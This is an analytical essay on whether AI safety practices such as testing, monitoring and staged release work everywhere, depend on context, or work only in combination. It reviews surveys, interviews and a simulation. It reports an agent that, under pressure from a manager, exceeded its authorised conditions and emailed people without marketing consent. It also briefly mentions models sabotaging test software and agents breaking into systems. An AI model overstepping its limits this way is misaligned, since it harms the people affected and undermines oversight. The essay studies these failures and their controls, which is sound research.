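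Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse and allow a few exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to make them and to test that it does. They originally treated intimate images made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that the model cannot detect whether the person consented. Many developers solve this by having their models refuse all requests for nudity. Users lose fairly little from that, whereas a model that refused to write any emails would be nearly useless.

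On the contingency view, testing for refusals should help most when an output is harmful in itself, or when a developer can accept refusing the whole category of requests. It should help least when a harmless-looking output becomes harmful because of information the model doesn't have.

The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay overstates their argument. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them. A model that lacks a dangerous ability cannot give it to a criminal in any context, unless someone supplies the model with tools or further training. Tests of ability can therefore be informative across many deployments even when tests of refusal are not. A tester could also recognize that an agent is behaving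 badly when it breaks into a computer to finish its task, without knowing who the customer is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also judged in 2024 that open models added little risk by helping people find software vulnerabilities, but models have since become far better at this, so that judgment may no longer hold.

A more common argument for this view is that the same action does more harm in some places than in others. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this. For example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. But this is compatible with the view that practices work everywhere, since a test that halves the number of spills works in both places.

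The contingency view depends on evidence that deployment changes how much a practice achieves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it might. Model outputs vary greatly with the prompt, and many products include software that gives the model documents, tools and instructions that may be missing from the developer's tests. A company that connects its own software directly to a model may not get the safeguards in the developer's public app, and one that runs a customised model in a private data centre faces different security problems.

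These are good reasons to doubt that a laboratory result will carry over, but Strauss and colleagues counted research papers and did not measure how often results fail to carry over. Only 4% of the safety papers from five leading AI companies, and 6% of those from six universities, dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They also found little or no published research on how widely or how well outside companies add their own safeguards. Some developers have complained in interviews that safety tools are poorly tailored to their products, which is another reason for doubt but not a measurement either.

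### An agent under pressure at a small firm

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, September 2026) uses a simulation to measure how much a deployer's choices can matter. The deployer was a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security team and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. An AI agent had to email quarterly performance updates to clients. It could search a database of 415 invented contacts, look up portfolios, read the firm's documents and send emails, which were not delivered.

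The agent was supposed to write only to current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version of the database, 14 contacts met all three conditions. Voroshilov gave the agent one of two sets of standing instructions. The first listed the three conditions in a sentence. The second described the agent's job only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting, which Voroshilov believes is how small firms usually describe it.

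Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". The manager never told the agent to ignore a condition. If the agent asked for guidance, the manager told it to use its judgment or gave a similarly evasive answer.

The table shows the main results, all with the same DeepSeek model and database. The last three rows add controls that Voroshilov designed.

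| Conditions stated in the instructions? | Complaints from the manager | Added controls | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Up to 3 | None | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Yes | Up to 6 | None | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| No | Up to 6 | None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| No | Up to 6 | Purpose, permission, check, log | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| No | Up to 6 | Purpose, check, log | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
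| No | Up to 6 | Check, log | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, 4 of 15 runs against 13 of 15. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 400 experiments if the instructions made no difference. Voroshilov's abstract instead compares the 13 with "two of fifteen", which comes from the milder condition with three complaints, but the effect is large in both comparisons.

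In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, only 14 of whom were eligible. According to the abstract, 94% of them had no demonstrable marketing consent, but that figure is the share who were ineligible for any reason. In the detailed results, 131 people, or 60%, lacked consent. That is still serious, because using personal data for marketing without consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

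When the instructions stated the conditions, the agent often argued with the manager. In one run it replied that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". But it searched beyond the conditions in every run with three or more complaints, even when it emailed only eligible people. Someone monitoring the agent's searches would have seen a warning sign in all 15 runs in the second row, but in only four of them by monitoring the recipients.

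Someone who read only the emails might have seen nothing wrong, because each was accurate and well written but went to the wrong recipient. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires human review of a model's output in high-risk uses. Voroshilov argues that such review can catch a wrong figure but not a wrong recipient. The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since no reviewers took part.

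The firm's records also influenced which condition the agent dropped. In the main database, ignoring the investor condition enlarged the pool from 14 people to 94, and ignoring consent enlarged it to 140. The agent ignored the investor condition and respected consent. In another version, ignoring the investor condition gave only 19 people and ignoring consent gave 140, and the agent ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent gives up whichever condition is most convenient to drop, regardless of its legal weight. The first result does not fit this well, because the agent passed up the larger pool. It may have respected consent only when that left enough people to write to. On either explanation, two firms with the same agent and the same instructions could break different rules because their records differ.

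The experiment suggests that a developer who tests a model with precise instructions before deployment may see far fewer failures than a customer who later gives it vague ones. It does not show that the model matters less than the deployment, although Voroshilov claims this in the paper's subtitle. Every run used the same model, apart from two shortened runs with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so we don't know whether a better model would have stayed within the conditions without being told them. Voroshilov also never combined vague instructions with an undemanding manager, so we cannot tell whether leaving out the conditions does any harm when the manager demands little.

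The main result does not count against the view that safety practices work everywhere, either. Stating an agent's limits takes almost no effort, it helped a great deal here, and it is hard to think of a deployment where it would do harm.

### What the four controls did

Voroshilov designed the controls for firms without security engineers. "Purpose" shows the agent the authorised task at every turn. "Permission" makes the contact search refuse any query outside the conditions. "Persistence", the check in the table, blocks any proposed action that does not match the authorised purpose. "Proof" logs what the firm authorised and what the agent did. With all four in place, the agent never emailed an ineligible person, and in 13 of 15 runs it reached all 14 eligible people.

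Voroshilov then removed some of the controls to see which were necessary, a procedure called ablation, and concluded that each one is sufficient by itself. This cannot be right for the log if, as Voroshilov writes in the same paper, the log changes no behaviour. A firm with only a log should then expect the same 13 bad runs in 15 as a firm with no controls. The experiment could not have shown that the log alone is insufficient, because every run with any controls combined the log with at least one other. That the log has no effect is also an assumption, though a reasonable one. A log may still be worth having as evidence for a regulator.

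The evidence for the other controls is uneven. The agent never ran with permission as its only control. Purpose did well in the fifth row of the table, where the check was also present but never had to block anything. However, stating the conditions once in the instructions still left 4 bad runs in 15, so either repeating them helped or the fifth row's good result was due to chance.

The evidence is strongest for the check. When the log was the only other control, the check blocked between two and twelve attempts to send illegal emails in each run and let none through. But these runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 when all four controls were present, and in two of them the agent emailed nobody. A firm that relied on the check alone would therefore sometimes have failed to send legitimate emails.

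All of this comes from one author, Voroshilov, who invented the firm, wrote the manager's complaints, designed the controls and scored the results without a second judge. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The contacts were synthetic, and the controls were tested on only one model. The purpose control grew out of the experiment's own finding about instructions, so its success is weaker confirmation. Voroshilov acknowledges these limits and presents the result as proof that the failure can happen, without estimating how often it does.

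The paper also reports a fault in the simulation. In early runs, the database listed its most compliant contacts first and returned only fifty at a time, so an agent that searched too widely looked safe because it never reached the ineligible people. Voroshilov found the fault only by looking for ways the test might be preventing the agent from failing, and discarded 45 runs.

### Naming the feature in advance

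The main objection to the contingency view is that someone who says only "it depends" can never be wrong. The research on factories had a mild form of this problem. Sousa and Voss complain that researchers used so many different features of context that their results were hard to compare, and cite a survey that found 28 scales just for describing the type of plant, process or product.

Checking a long list of features also produces false discoveries. Suppose a researcher checks twenty features of AI deployments, none of which changes the effect of testing, and accepts any result that would arise by chance at most one time in twenty. If the checks are independent, the probability that at least one feature falsely appears to matter is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The researcher can then write a convincing explanation of why that feature matters.

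Perrow's argument meets the objection only if someone rates a system's complexity and coupling before it has an accident, since almost any system looks complex once investigators have traced how it failed. The advice to deploy AI only in highly reliable organisations has the same difficulty. It is circular if we call an organisation reliable because it has had no disasters, so we would have to judge the organisation by its habits instead.

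Narayanan and Kapoor do better because their argument implies a prediction that could fail. Training models to refuse should reduce the supply of inherently harmful content but do little about phishing. If losses from phishing fell after developers trained their models to refuse, and the fall had no other explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about phishing. Voroshilov's result also leads to the prediction that agents under pressure will break their limits much more often when nobody has stated those limits, and anyone with another model can check this.

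Claims this specific about where a practice works sometimes fail. Several researchers looked for a difference between the approaches to quality that small and large manufacturers need, and found none. The similar claim that testing AI before release achieves little at small developers could be just as wrong.

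## The view that practices work only in combination

A test can find a dangerous fault, but people must then have the authority and the means to delay the release, repair the model or withdraw it from customers. Supporters of the configurational view conclude that it makes little sense to ask how much harm testing prevents by itself, and would rather ask which combinations of practices and conditions lead to safe deployments.

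### Conjunction, equifinality and asymmetry

*Embracing Causal Complexity* (Misangyi, Greckhamer and colleagues, 2017) reviews 96 management articles that look for such combinations and describes three features of complex causes.

Conjunction means that several causes produce an outcome together. For example, software that flags suspicious accounts prevents fraud only if someone reads the flags and can close the accounts.

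Equifinality means that several routes lead to the same outcome. A hospital might prevent wrong drug doses either by having a pharmacist check every answer an AI system gives or by limiting the system to looking up doses in an approved table, without needing both.

Asymmetry means a condition that helps in one combination may be irrelevant or harmful in another. Suppose a developer publishes the exact wording of a request that tricks its model into writing malicious software. If the model is hosted and the developer has already fixed the fault, other developers can use the information to fix their own models. If the model is open-weight, the copies people have downloaded stay vulnerable, and more people now know how to exploit them.

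Misangyi and colleagues illustrate all three features with a 2008 study of 2,841 business units, which found seven combinations of conditions associated with high performance in manufacturing. Large units did well in industries with plenty of resources. Units that were not large did well if they belonged to highly diversified corporations and their industries were neither very competitive nor changing fast. Asking only whether size was good for performance would therefore not give a useful answer.

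A contingency theorist would also say that the effect of size depends on the setting. But Furnari, Crilly and colleagues (2020) point out in *Capturing Causal Complexity* that contingency researchers usually consider only two or three factors at once. These researchers also hold other factors constant to isolate one, which can hide that one safeguard substitutes for another. Configurational researchers compare whole cases instead. They might find that monitoring a hosted model helps only when combined with staged access and fast withdrawal, and that some developers do equally well without any of the three.

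A drawback of this approach is that the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and eight can combine in 256.

### Two routes to a safe deployment

The following two routes are illustrations and do not describe real companies.

In the first case, a developer offers a hosted agent that books travel. When the agent can't find a seat, it sometimes cancels the customer's existing trip, a fault that nobody found in testing. The developer gives 500 customers access, and its monitoring shows nine wrongly cancelled trips on the first day. The developer switches off the booking function within an hour and repairs the fault.

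Each of the three practices would have achieved much less without the other two. Without monitoring, the developer would have learned nothing from the first 500 customers and might have gone on to admit a million, and at the same rate the agent would have cancelled 18,000 trips a day. Without staged access, the monitoring would have worked just as well, but only after a million customers had the agent. Without fast withdrawal, staff would have watched the cancellations continue. But an incomplete combination could still have helped, since monitoring and withdrawal would eventually have ended the cancellations without staged access.

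In the second route, a developer wants to publish an open-weight model but worries that it could help criminals write malicious software. The developer can't monitor downloaded copies or withdraw them. Staged access achieves little, because one early user can pass the parameters on to everyone else. So the developer does more before release. It tests for three months instead of three weeks, and has testers retrain copies of the model to remove its refusals. The testers find that these copies can help write malicious software. The developer then trains a new version without the documents that taught this ability, and publishes that version only after the testers have failed to restore it.

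Either route could result in equally few people being harmed, but the second depends heavily on how well the testers predict what criminals will try in the years after release. A regulator who required both developers to follow the first one's practices would make the second spend money on monitoring that can't work.

### Testing whole combinations

Supporters of this view, like those of the other two, have to write down their predictions in advance and test them. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by saying that part of the combination was missing.

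Three years before Delery and Doty published their study of banks, Doty had done this with William Glick and George Huber. Their paper, *Fit, Equifinality, and Organizational Effectiveness* (1993), tested two well-known configurational theories. Henry Mintzberg's theory described five pure types of organisation, such as the "machine" organisation, each of which should do best in conditions that favour its structure. In Raymond Miles and Charles Snow's theory of strategy, "defenders" protect an established market, "prospectors" look for new products and markets, and "analyzers" do some of both.

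Doty, Glick and Huber tested Mintzberg's theory by having experts score each pure type on fifteen features of its design, such as how centralised it was, and six features of its circumstances. Top executives at 128 American organisations in various industries provided data, and 85 of the organisations responded again a year later. The researchers then calculated how far each organisation was from each pure type. If the theory was right, organisations closer to the appropriate type should have been more effective.

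Organisations did not tend to have the designs that Mintzberg's theory predicted for their circumstances, and those that did were no more effective than the rest. Five correlations between effectiveness and closeness to a type were statistically significant, but in four of them the organisations closer to the type were less effective. The same method, applied to the same organisations, did support Miles and Snow's theory. Doty, Glick and Huber reasonably took this as a sign that the method was sound, though they may have translated one theory into numbers better than the other.

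Of the 218 articles that had cited the study by about 2011, only five mentioned the negative result, and none discussed what it meant for Mintzberg's theory. Still, the study shows that a claim about whole combinations can be specific enough to fail a test.

*Building Better Causal Theories* (Fiss, 2011) re-examined Miles and Snow's types with data on high-technology firms. It used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that compares cases to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. None of the eight features of structure, strategy and environment that Fiss examined correlated significantly with high performance, but six combinations consistently went with it. Some of these combinations were variants of each other. For example, among firms that competed on low cost, a complex administration and a slowly changing environment could substitute for each other.

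Only three combinations were associated with very high performance, and none was consistently associated with poor performance. There seemed to be many more ways to fail than to succeed. If the same is true of AI deployments, investigators could learn a lot about why particular deployments went wrong without learning which combination of practices would have been safe.

Fiss's results are tentative. He had too few firms in each combination to run significance tests, and the six combinations accounted for only about 36% of high performance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average firm in the sample already scored 0.69 for high performance, while the combinations scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for how consistently their members performed well. With so many possible combinations, a few might have scored this high by chance.

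He also points out that a necessary condition can have a weak correlation with success. Suppose that 80 of 100 developers test their models, that ten of those 80 also have someone with the power to delay a release, and that only these ten avoid serious incidents. Every safe developer tests, but the correlation between testing and safety is only about 0.17 because 70 developers test and still have serious incidents. A researcher who studied only testing could easily conclude that it hardly matters. But a useless practice would also have a weak correlation with safety, so a weak correlation is no evidence for the configurational view either.

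### A formula in which one weak area limits the whole

A recent proposal about AI governance takes this form. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, divide an organisation's governance into three areas: structure (such as ethics boards and clear lines of responsibility), procedure (such as audits and incident response) and relations (such as staff training and consulting the people affected). Writing s, p and r for the strength of each area, they propose that

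effectiveness = s^α × p^β × r^γ × (1 + δ × s × p × r)

The exponents α, β and γ determine how much each area matters, and δ is the extra benefit when the areas reinforce one another. Because the formula multiplies the areas, a weak one lowers the total.

For example, suppose all the exponents are 1, δ is 0, and each area is scored between 0 and 1. A company with excellent structure and procedure but almost no training or consultation might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an effectiveness of 0.081. A mediocre company that scores 0.5 in every area has an effectiveness of 0.125, about 50% higher. Averaging the scores would reverse the ranking, with 0.63 for the first company and 0.5 for the second.

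Jafari and colleagues call their framework "primarily conceptual" and list the formula among the propositions that future research should test. Twelve experts rated the framework favourably, but their ratings do not show that companies with one weak area cause more harm. The formula's results also depend heavily on its exponents. If the exponent for relations were 0.1 instead of 1, a score of 0.1 in that area would reduce effectiveness by only about 21%.

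The formula is also only partly configurational. It includes conjunction but not asymmetry, because strengthening any area always helps as long as none is at zero. A supporter of the universal view could accept that. The formula is hard to believe when an area is at zero, because it implies that a company with no training or consultation gets no benefit from its tests. Testing and incident review both seem to belong under procedure, so the formula also does not specify whether they need each other. It implies only that they need a capable organisation around them.

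### What a good test result needs

A more concrete argument concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that relied heavily on tests of the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the conclusions of six outside reviewers after about four person-months of work. One objection, an organisational one, was that test results alone can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, however carefully designed the tests are.

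The reviewers give four reasons. Developers keep updating models between major releases, so without strict version control, a good test result for one version may not apply to the next. The testing software could be faulty, or the model could even sabotage it, so someone independent has to check it. Commercial pressure may override the results unless governance gives someone the authority to veto a deployment. The people who design and interpret the tests have to be competent and work in a culture where staff can report mistakes without blame. The reviewers think a gap in any one of these areas is enough to undermine confidence in the deployment.

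Their example for version control is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Earlier checks of the underlying product did not prevent it. Being able to update every customer's system quickly helps a developer repair faults, but it can also spread them quickly if nobody checks the updates.

The reviewers rely mainly on established practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and medical devices, where product testing is never considered enough. They do not compare harm at organisations with and without the four safeguards. They were unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The company may also have had good version control and governance that it did not describe.

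Their argument is about what justifies confidence in a deployment, not what reduces harm. A bad test result depends less on other practices than a good one does. If a test shows that a model will break into computers to finish a task, a manager who can stop the release has a reason to do so, even if the company's version control is poor. If the test finds nothing, she still needs to know that the company will ship the version it tested, that the testing software worked and that the testers knew what to look for. So testing may prevent harm in a badly organised company if it finds a problem, but a clean result there gives little reason for confidence.

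### Practices as spare layers

The main alternative to the configurational view is that practices are redundant layers, each useful alone and each catching some of what the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth. Jafari and colleagues use the same idea elsewhere in their paper, in an equation for risk where each safeguard removes a fraction of the remaining risk. If testing prevents half of 100 incidents and monitoring prevents half of the rest, 25 remain, and a company that used only one of the two would still halve its incidents.

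The value of extra safeguards depends on whether they fail at the same time. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, which makes nine of the safeguards useless. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends often prioritising a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. That paper is about techniques for making models safe, but the same reasoning applies to organisations. Pre-deployment testing and staged release are not independent if the same manager, under pressure from the same deadline, interprets the results of both.

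Some evidence suggests that legal safeguards fail together. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 against nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and an American risk management framework. The same incidents tended to escape several provisions. However, the study measured compliance, not how much harm the provisions prevented. A collection of incidents also leaves out cases where a safeguard prevented an incident, so it can't be used to estimate how often one safeguard made up for the failure of another.

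The study also found that compliance with the AI Act was 17 times higher when an organisation's own monitoring had detected the incident. This could mean that monitoring makes other obligations easier to meet, or that well-run organisations both monitor their systems and comply with the law. The study warns against reading the figure as cause and effect.

### Telling layers from combinations

To tell the two views apart, we need to know what happens when an organisation uses one practice without the other. The table shows how many of 100 incidents would remain under three possibilities, again with invented numbers.

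| Practices in use | Independent layers | Layers with the same blind spots | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Testing only | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Monitoring only | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 25 | 50 | 25 |

A researcher who compared only organisations that both test and monitor with organisations that do neither would find the same fall in incidents, from 100 to 25, for independent layers and for a combination. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs the middle rows to check whether monitoring reduces incidents by a larger proportion where the organisation also tests. With independent layers, monitoring halves incidents whether or not the organisation tests. With shared blind spots, monitoring reduces incidents by a smaller proportion where the organisation tests, and in this example it doesn't reduce them at all. In a combination, the reduction is larger where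 the organisation tests, and in this example it is 75% with testing and zero without.

Organisations in the middle rows may be hard to find. Misangyi and colleagues note that organisations' features tend to fall into coherent patterns, so many combinations never occur. A developer that takes safety seriously will probably both test and monitor, and one that only tests may be unusual in other ways. An experimenter can create the missing rows by removing one safeguard at a time, as Voroshilov did with the simulated Hong Kong firm.

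Whether two practices work only in combination probably depends on which two they are. Finding a fault and having the power to delay the release are two steps of one safeguard, and neither prevents much harm alone. But testing with the power to delay a release is a complete safeguard, and so is monitoring with the power to withdraw a model, so each of these safeguards can back up the other. If this is right, removing the power to delay should eliminate most of the benefit of testing, while removing monitoring should leave most of it intact.

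It also narrows the gap with the universal view. The standard suggested earlier for testing, that the result must reach someone who could still stop the release, already includes both steps. A defender of the universal view may therefore be describing as one practice what a configurational researcher would call a combination, and the two could agree about its effect. They would still disagree about whether it works in every setting and whether a law that requires only the first step does any good.

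## What surveys and interviews of AI developers show

The universal, contingency and configurational views are claims about the effects of safety practices, but most research on AI companies asks people what they do and what they think of it. Their answers are most useful for judging whether companies adopt these practices and carry them out faithfully. They also point to obstacles that could make a practice fail at one company even if it works at another.

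### Expert opinion in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey sent to 92 experts in April and May 2023, of whom 51 (55%) replied. Twenty-five respondents worked at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the rest worked at universities, think tanks or non-profits. Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

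| What AGI companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other AGI companies | 1.7 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 1.3 |

The respondents agreed with nearly everything, and under 5% of their ratings expressed any disagreement. The average score over all 50 statements was 1.39, so staged release scored about average. None of the statements covered finding out why an incident happened, which is different from reporting it.

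Support for assessing risks before deployment varied with the setting. The score was 1.9 for powerful models in general, 1.1 for repeating the assessment after a significant update to a deployed model, and 1.0 for models that a company uses only internally. Respondents may have thought the practice does less good in those last two settings or isn't worth the cost, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons. Opinions about internal use may have changed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

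Schuett and colleagues suspect that specific deployment strategies, including staged release, scored lower because the right strategy may depend on context. They also think that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. People can easily agree that companies should take "extensive measures" to identify risks when they haven't been told what the measures are or how long they would delay a release.

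The statements came partly from what the companies already did or planned to do. Respondents from AGI companies agreed with them more strongly on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The company respondents may have understood the dangers better, but they may also have been endorsing their own employers' practices.

Experts can be wrong about how much a practice achieves even when they all agree. In Ontario, for example, the surgical checklist achieved much less than the WHO had hoped. The questions in the 2023 survey also covered only a handful of very large developers, so strong agreement that OpenAI should test its models is weak evidence on whether a clinic should run its own tests.

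### Adoption without support

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and making a model's decisions explainable, as well as safety. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops; some used more than one method. Only two ran controlled experiments. Most participants were in the United States or Europe, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

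Adoption of safety practices seems to have grown considerably. In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested whether their systems treated groups of people differently. Developers who had run such tests often did so after a public scandal or because one employee cared about the issue. Since 2023, many developers have described established testing procedures and colleagues with dedicated roles. Some companies now keep internal databases of failures that users report, which is a first step towards incident review.

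Most of the evidence for this trend compares different people in different studies, so part of the change could be due to whom the researchers recruited. In one study, researchers avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees also felt that the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously, but their impressions are weak evidence of what companies did.

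More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give safety work lower priority than building and launching products. Staff said they had time only for superficial bias checks and that managers resisted anything that would delay a launch. Start-ups found it harder to make room for safety work than large technology companies with dedicated teams did.

More than 100 studies also report that guidelines and tools are too general to use. For example, the standard software for measuring fairness suits systems that sort people into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. It is little help in finding out whether a chatbot is emotionally manipulating its users. Even for credit decisions, a bank may struggle to measure discrimination because the law limits what data it can collect about customers' race or sex.

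These counts are rough because they give a study with a dozen interviewees the same weight as a survey of a thousand executives. People who work on responsible AI also have a reason to say that it needs more staff. But the same complaints recur over six years and in many kinds of company, so they are hard to dismiss.

A company can also adopt a tool and use it badly. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to justify calling the model fair. A survey of adoption would count both groups as users of the tools. If false reassurance from the results led their managers to release a faulty model, the tool would have done harm.

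Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork that change nothing about its products. Their main precedent comes from personnel management, where Edelman showed that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up formal procedures, which they could do without real reform following. Courts sometimes treated these procedures as evidence of diligence even when employers' practices stayed the same. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening with AI, but they did not measure it.

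Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict who will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The review therefore provides little evidence about the large developers that the new state laws mainly target. Staff at those developers may face greater pressure to release quickly but also have far more money for testing.

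### When a company builds on someone else's model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has to share the safety work with that model's supplier. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Lin and colleagues interviewed 18 developers who build on other people's models and surveyed another 86. They also classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

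Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing the safety of the model they used, but their methods varied greatly. One picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe, while another used automatic scores to flag doubtful answers for people to check. Interviewees seemed to do much less when choosing a model. Only five mentioned looking into the model's robustness or ethical problems, and three mentioned examining the data used to train or adjust it. Eight relied on the reputation or procedures of the company that supplied it.

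The finding that developers neglect these early checks is less certain than the rest. The survey asked about frequency of use only for practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded all the checks made when choosing a model. The finding therefore rests on what 18 people mentioned in interviews of about an hour, and some may have done checks they didn't mention. On the other hand, the interviewees may have been unusually careful. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users to get 13 of their interviews, and those who agreed were probably more interested in safety than most.

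The two difficulties that survey respondents agreed with most were a lack of staff and poor documentation. One interviewee said that the available benchmarks often did not match their task. Poor documentation matters because, as suggested earlier, a small company could rely on its supplier's tests if they covered the relevant dangers. The company can't check whether they do if it can't find out what the supplier tested.

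Deng and colleagues describe suppliers who train a model without seeing how people use the products built on it, while the makers of those products know little about how the model was designed. Each could test its own part competently and still miss a fault that appears only when the model and product are combined. If the supplier doesn't hear about the resulting incident, it cannot fix the model for its other customers.

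Gao and colleagues present company size as one reason practices vary. One interviewee had to encrypt datasets before transferring them, under a written company policy. Another interviewee's team had only a verbal agreement not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. Gao and colleagues describe the first interviewee as working for a large company and the second as working for a small team, but their table of participants lists both under small organisations, so the contrast is poor evidence about the effect of size.

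The following table compares what worried developers with what went wrong in the recorded incidents. An incident can appear in more than one row.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) | Importance in the survey (1 to 5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to adjust the model | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Model leaks private data | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
| Data used to train the original model | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |
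| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |

The three concerns that developers rated most important account for few of the incidents, while the three they rated least important account for many. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. That may be right, but the ratings differ very little, and the pattern has other possible explanations. Outsiders who report an incident can see that a system gave a biased answer, but they can rarely tell that the training data caused it. Privacy leaks may be rare in the database because developers take so much care to prevent them.

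Gao and colleagues also say that the frequent failures raise questions about whether developers' testing is effective. The incidents can't be used to judge this, because the database leaves out the failures that testing prevented. There could be 440 cases of unreliable models whether testing prevented thousands more or none. The interviewees also may not have built any of the systems involved.

### Benchmark makers who don't use benchmarks

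A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. Benchmarks appeal to people who want one test for every company, such as the attorneys general who asked Congress for consistent benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found that they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on hostile testing, logs of user activity, and user feedback, and kept changing their evaluations as they learned more.

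Participants said that published benchmarks become less useful over time, partly because developers may train later models on the published prompts, deliberately or not. A good score then no longer shows how a model handles a new request. One participant therefore gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The others lacked the time, money or incentive, and one dropped his plans to maintain his benchmark because he had heard so little about whether anybody used it.

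Participants also found it hard to define what they were measuring. One, who worked on mental health, organised training sessions and several rounds of scoring because even clinical experts struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Another thought that a benchmark should record such disagreements, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. If she is right, the same model could need different standards in different deployments, which a single pass mark would not show.

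One participant saw benchmarks partly as publicity that lets a company call its product "okay", and another feared that benchmarks would give developers a false sense of safety.

These interviews suggest that some people who know benchmarks well prefer tests fitted to a particular product. The sample may be unrepresentative, because it consisted of five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media. The interviews also don't show that fitted tests find more faults than benchmarks do, and outsiders can't compare the two because companies rarely publish their internal evaluations. A regulator may distrust fitted tests, because a company that designs its own can make them easy to pass.

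### Practices that firms copy from one another

A practice that many different companies adopt does not necessarily work in many different settings. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024) uses two theories of adoption. Contingency theory predicts that firms will manage AI risks in different ways because their circumstances differ. Institutional theory predicts that they will become more alike, partly because they face the same laws and public expectations. Firms may also copy one another when they are unsure what to do, which sociologists call mimetic isomorphism.

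McGee interviewed one person at each of nine British financial firms in the summer of 2023. One firm avoided AI. Four had mostly used it to improve existing systems, such as models that forecast investments, and had not changed how they managed risk. The other four had used it for new purposes, such as auditing financial advice or summarising calls, and had changed their procedures. Between them, they had introduced fallback plans, more frequent audits and teams that mixed AI developers with risk experts. How a firm used AI seemed to determine how much it changed its procedures, as contingency theory would predict.

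But the firms also had a lot in common. All eight that used AI had people check its output, and many interviewees said financial regulation made testing necessary. Institutional theory would predict this, so both theories could be partly right, though neither implies that the practices make anyone safer.

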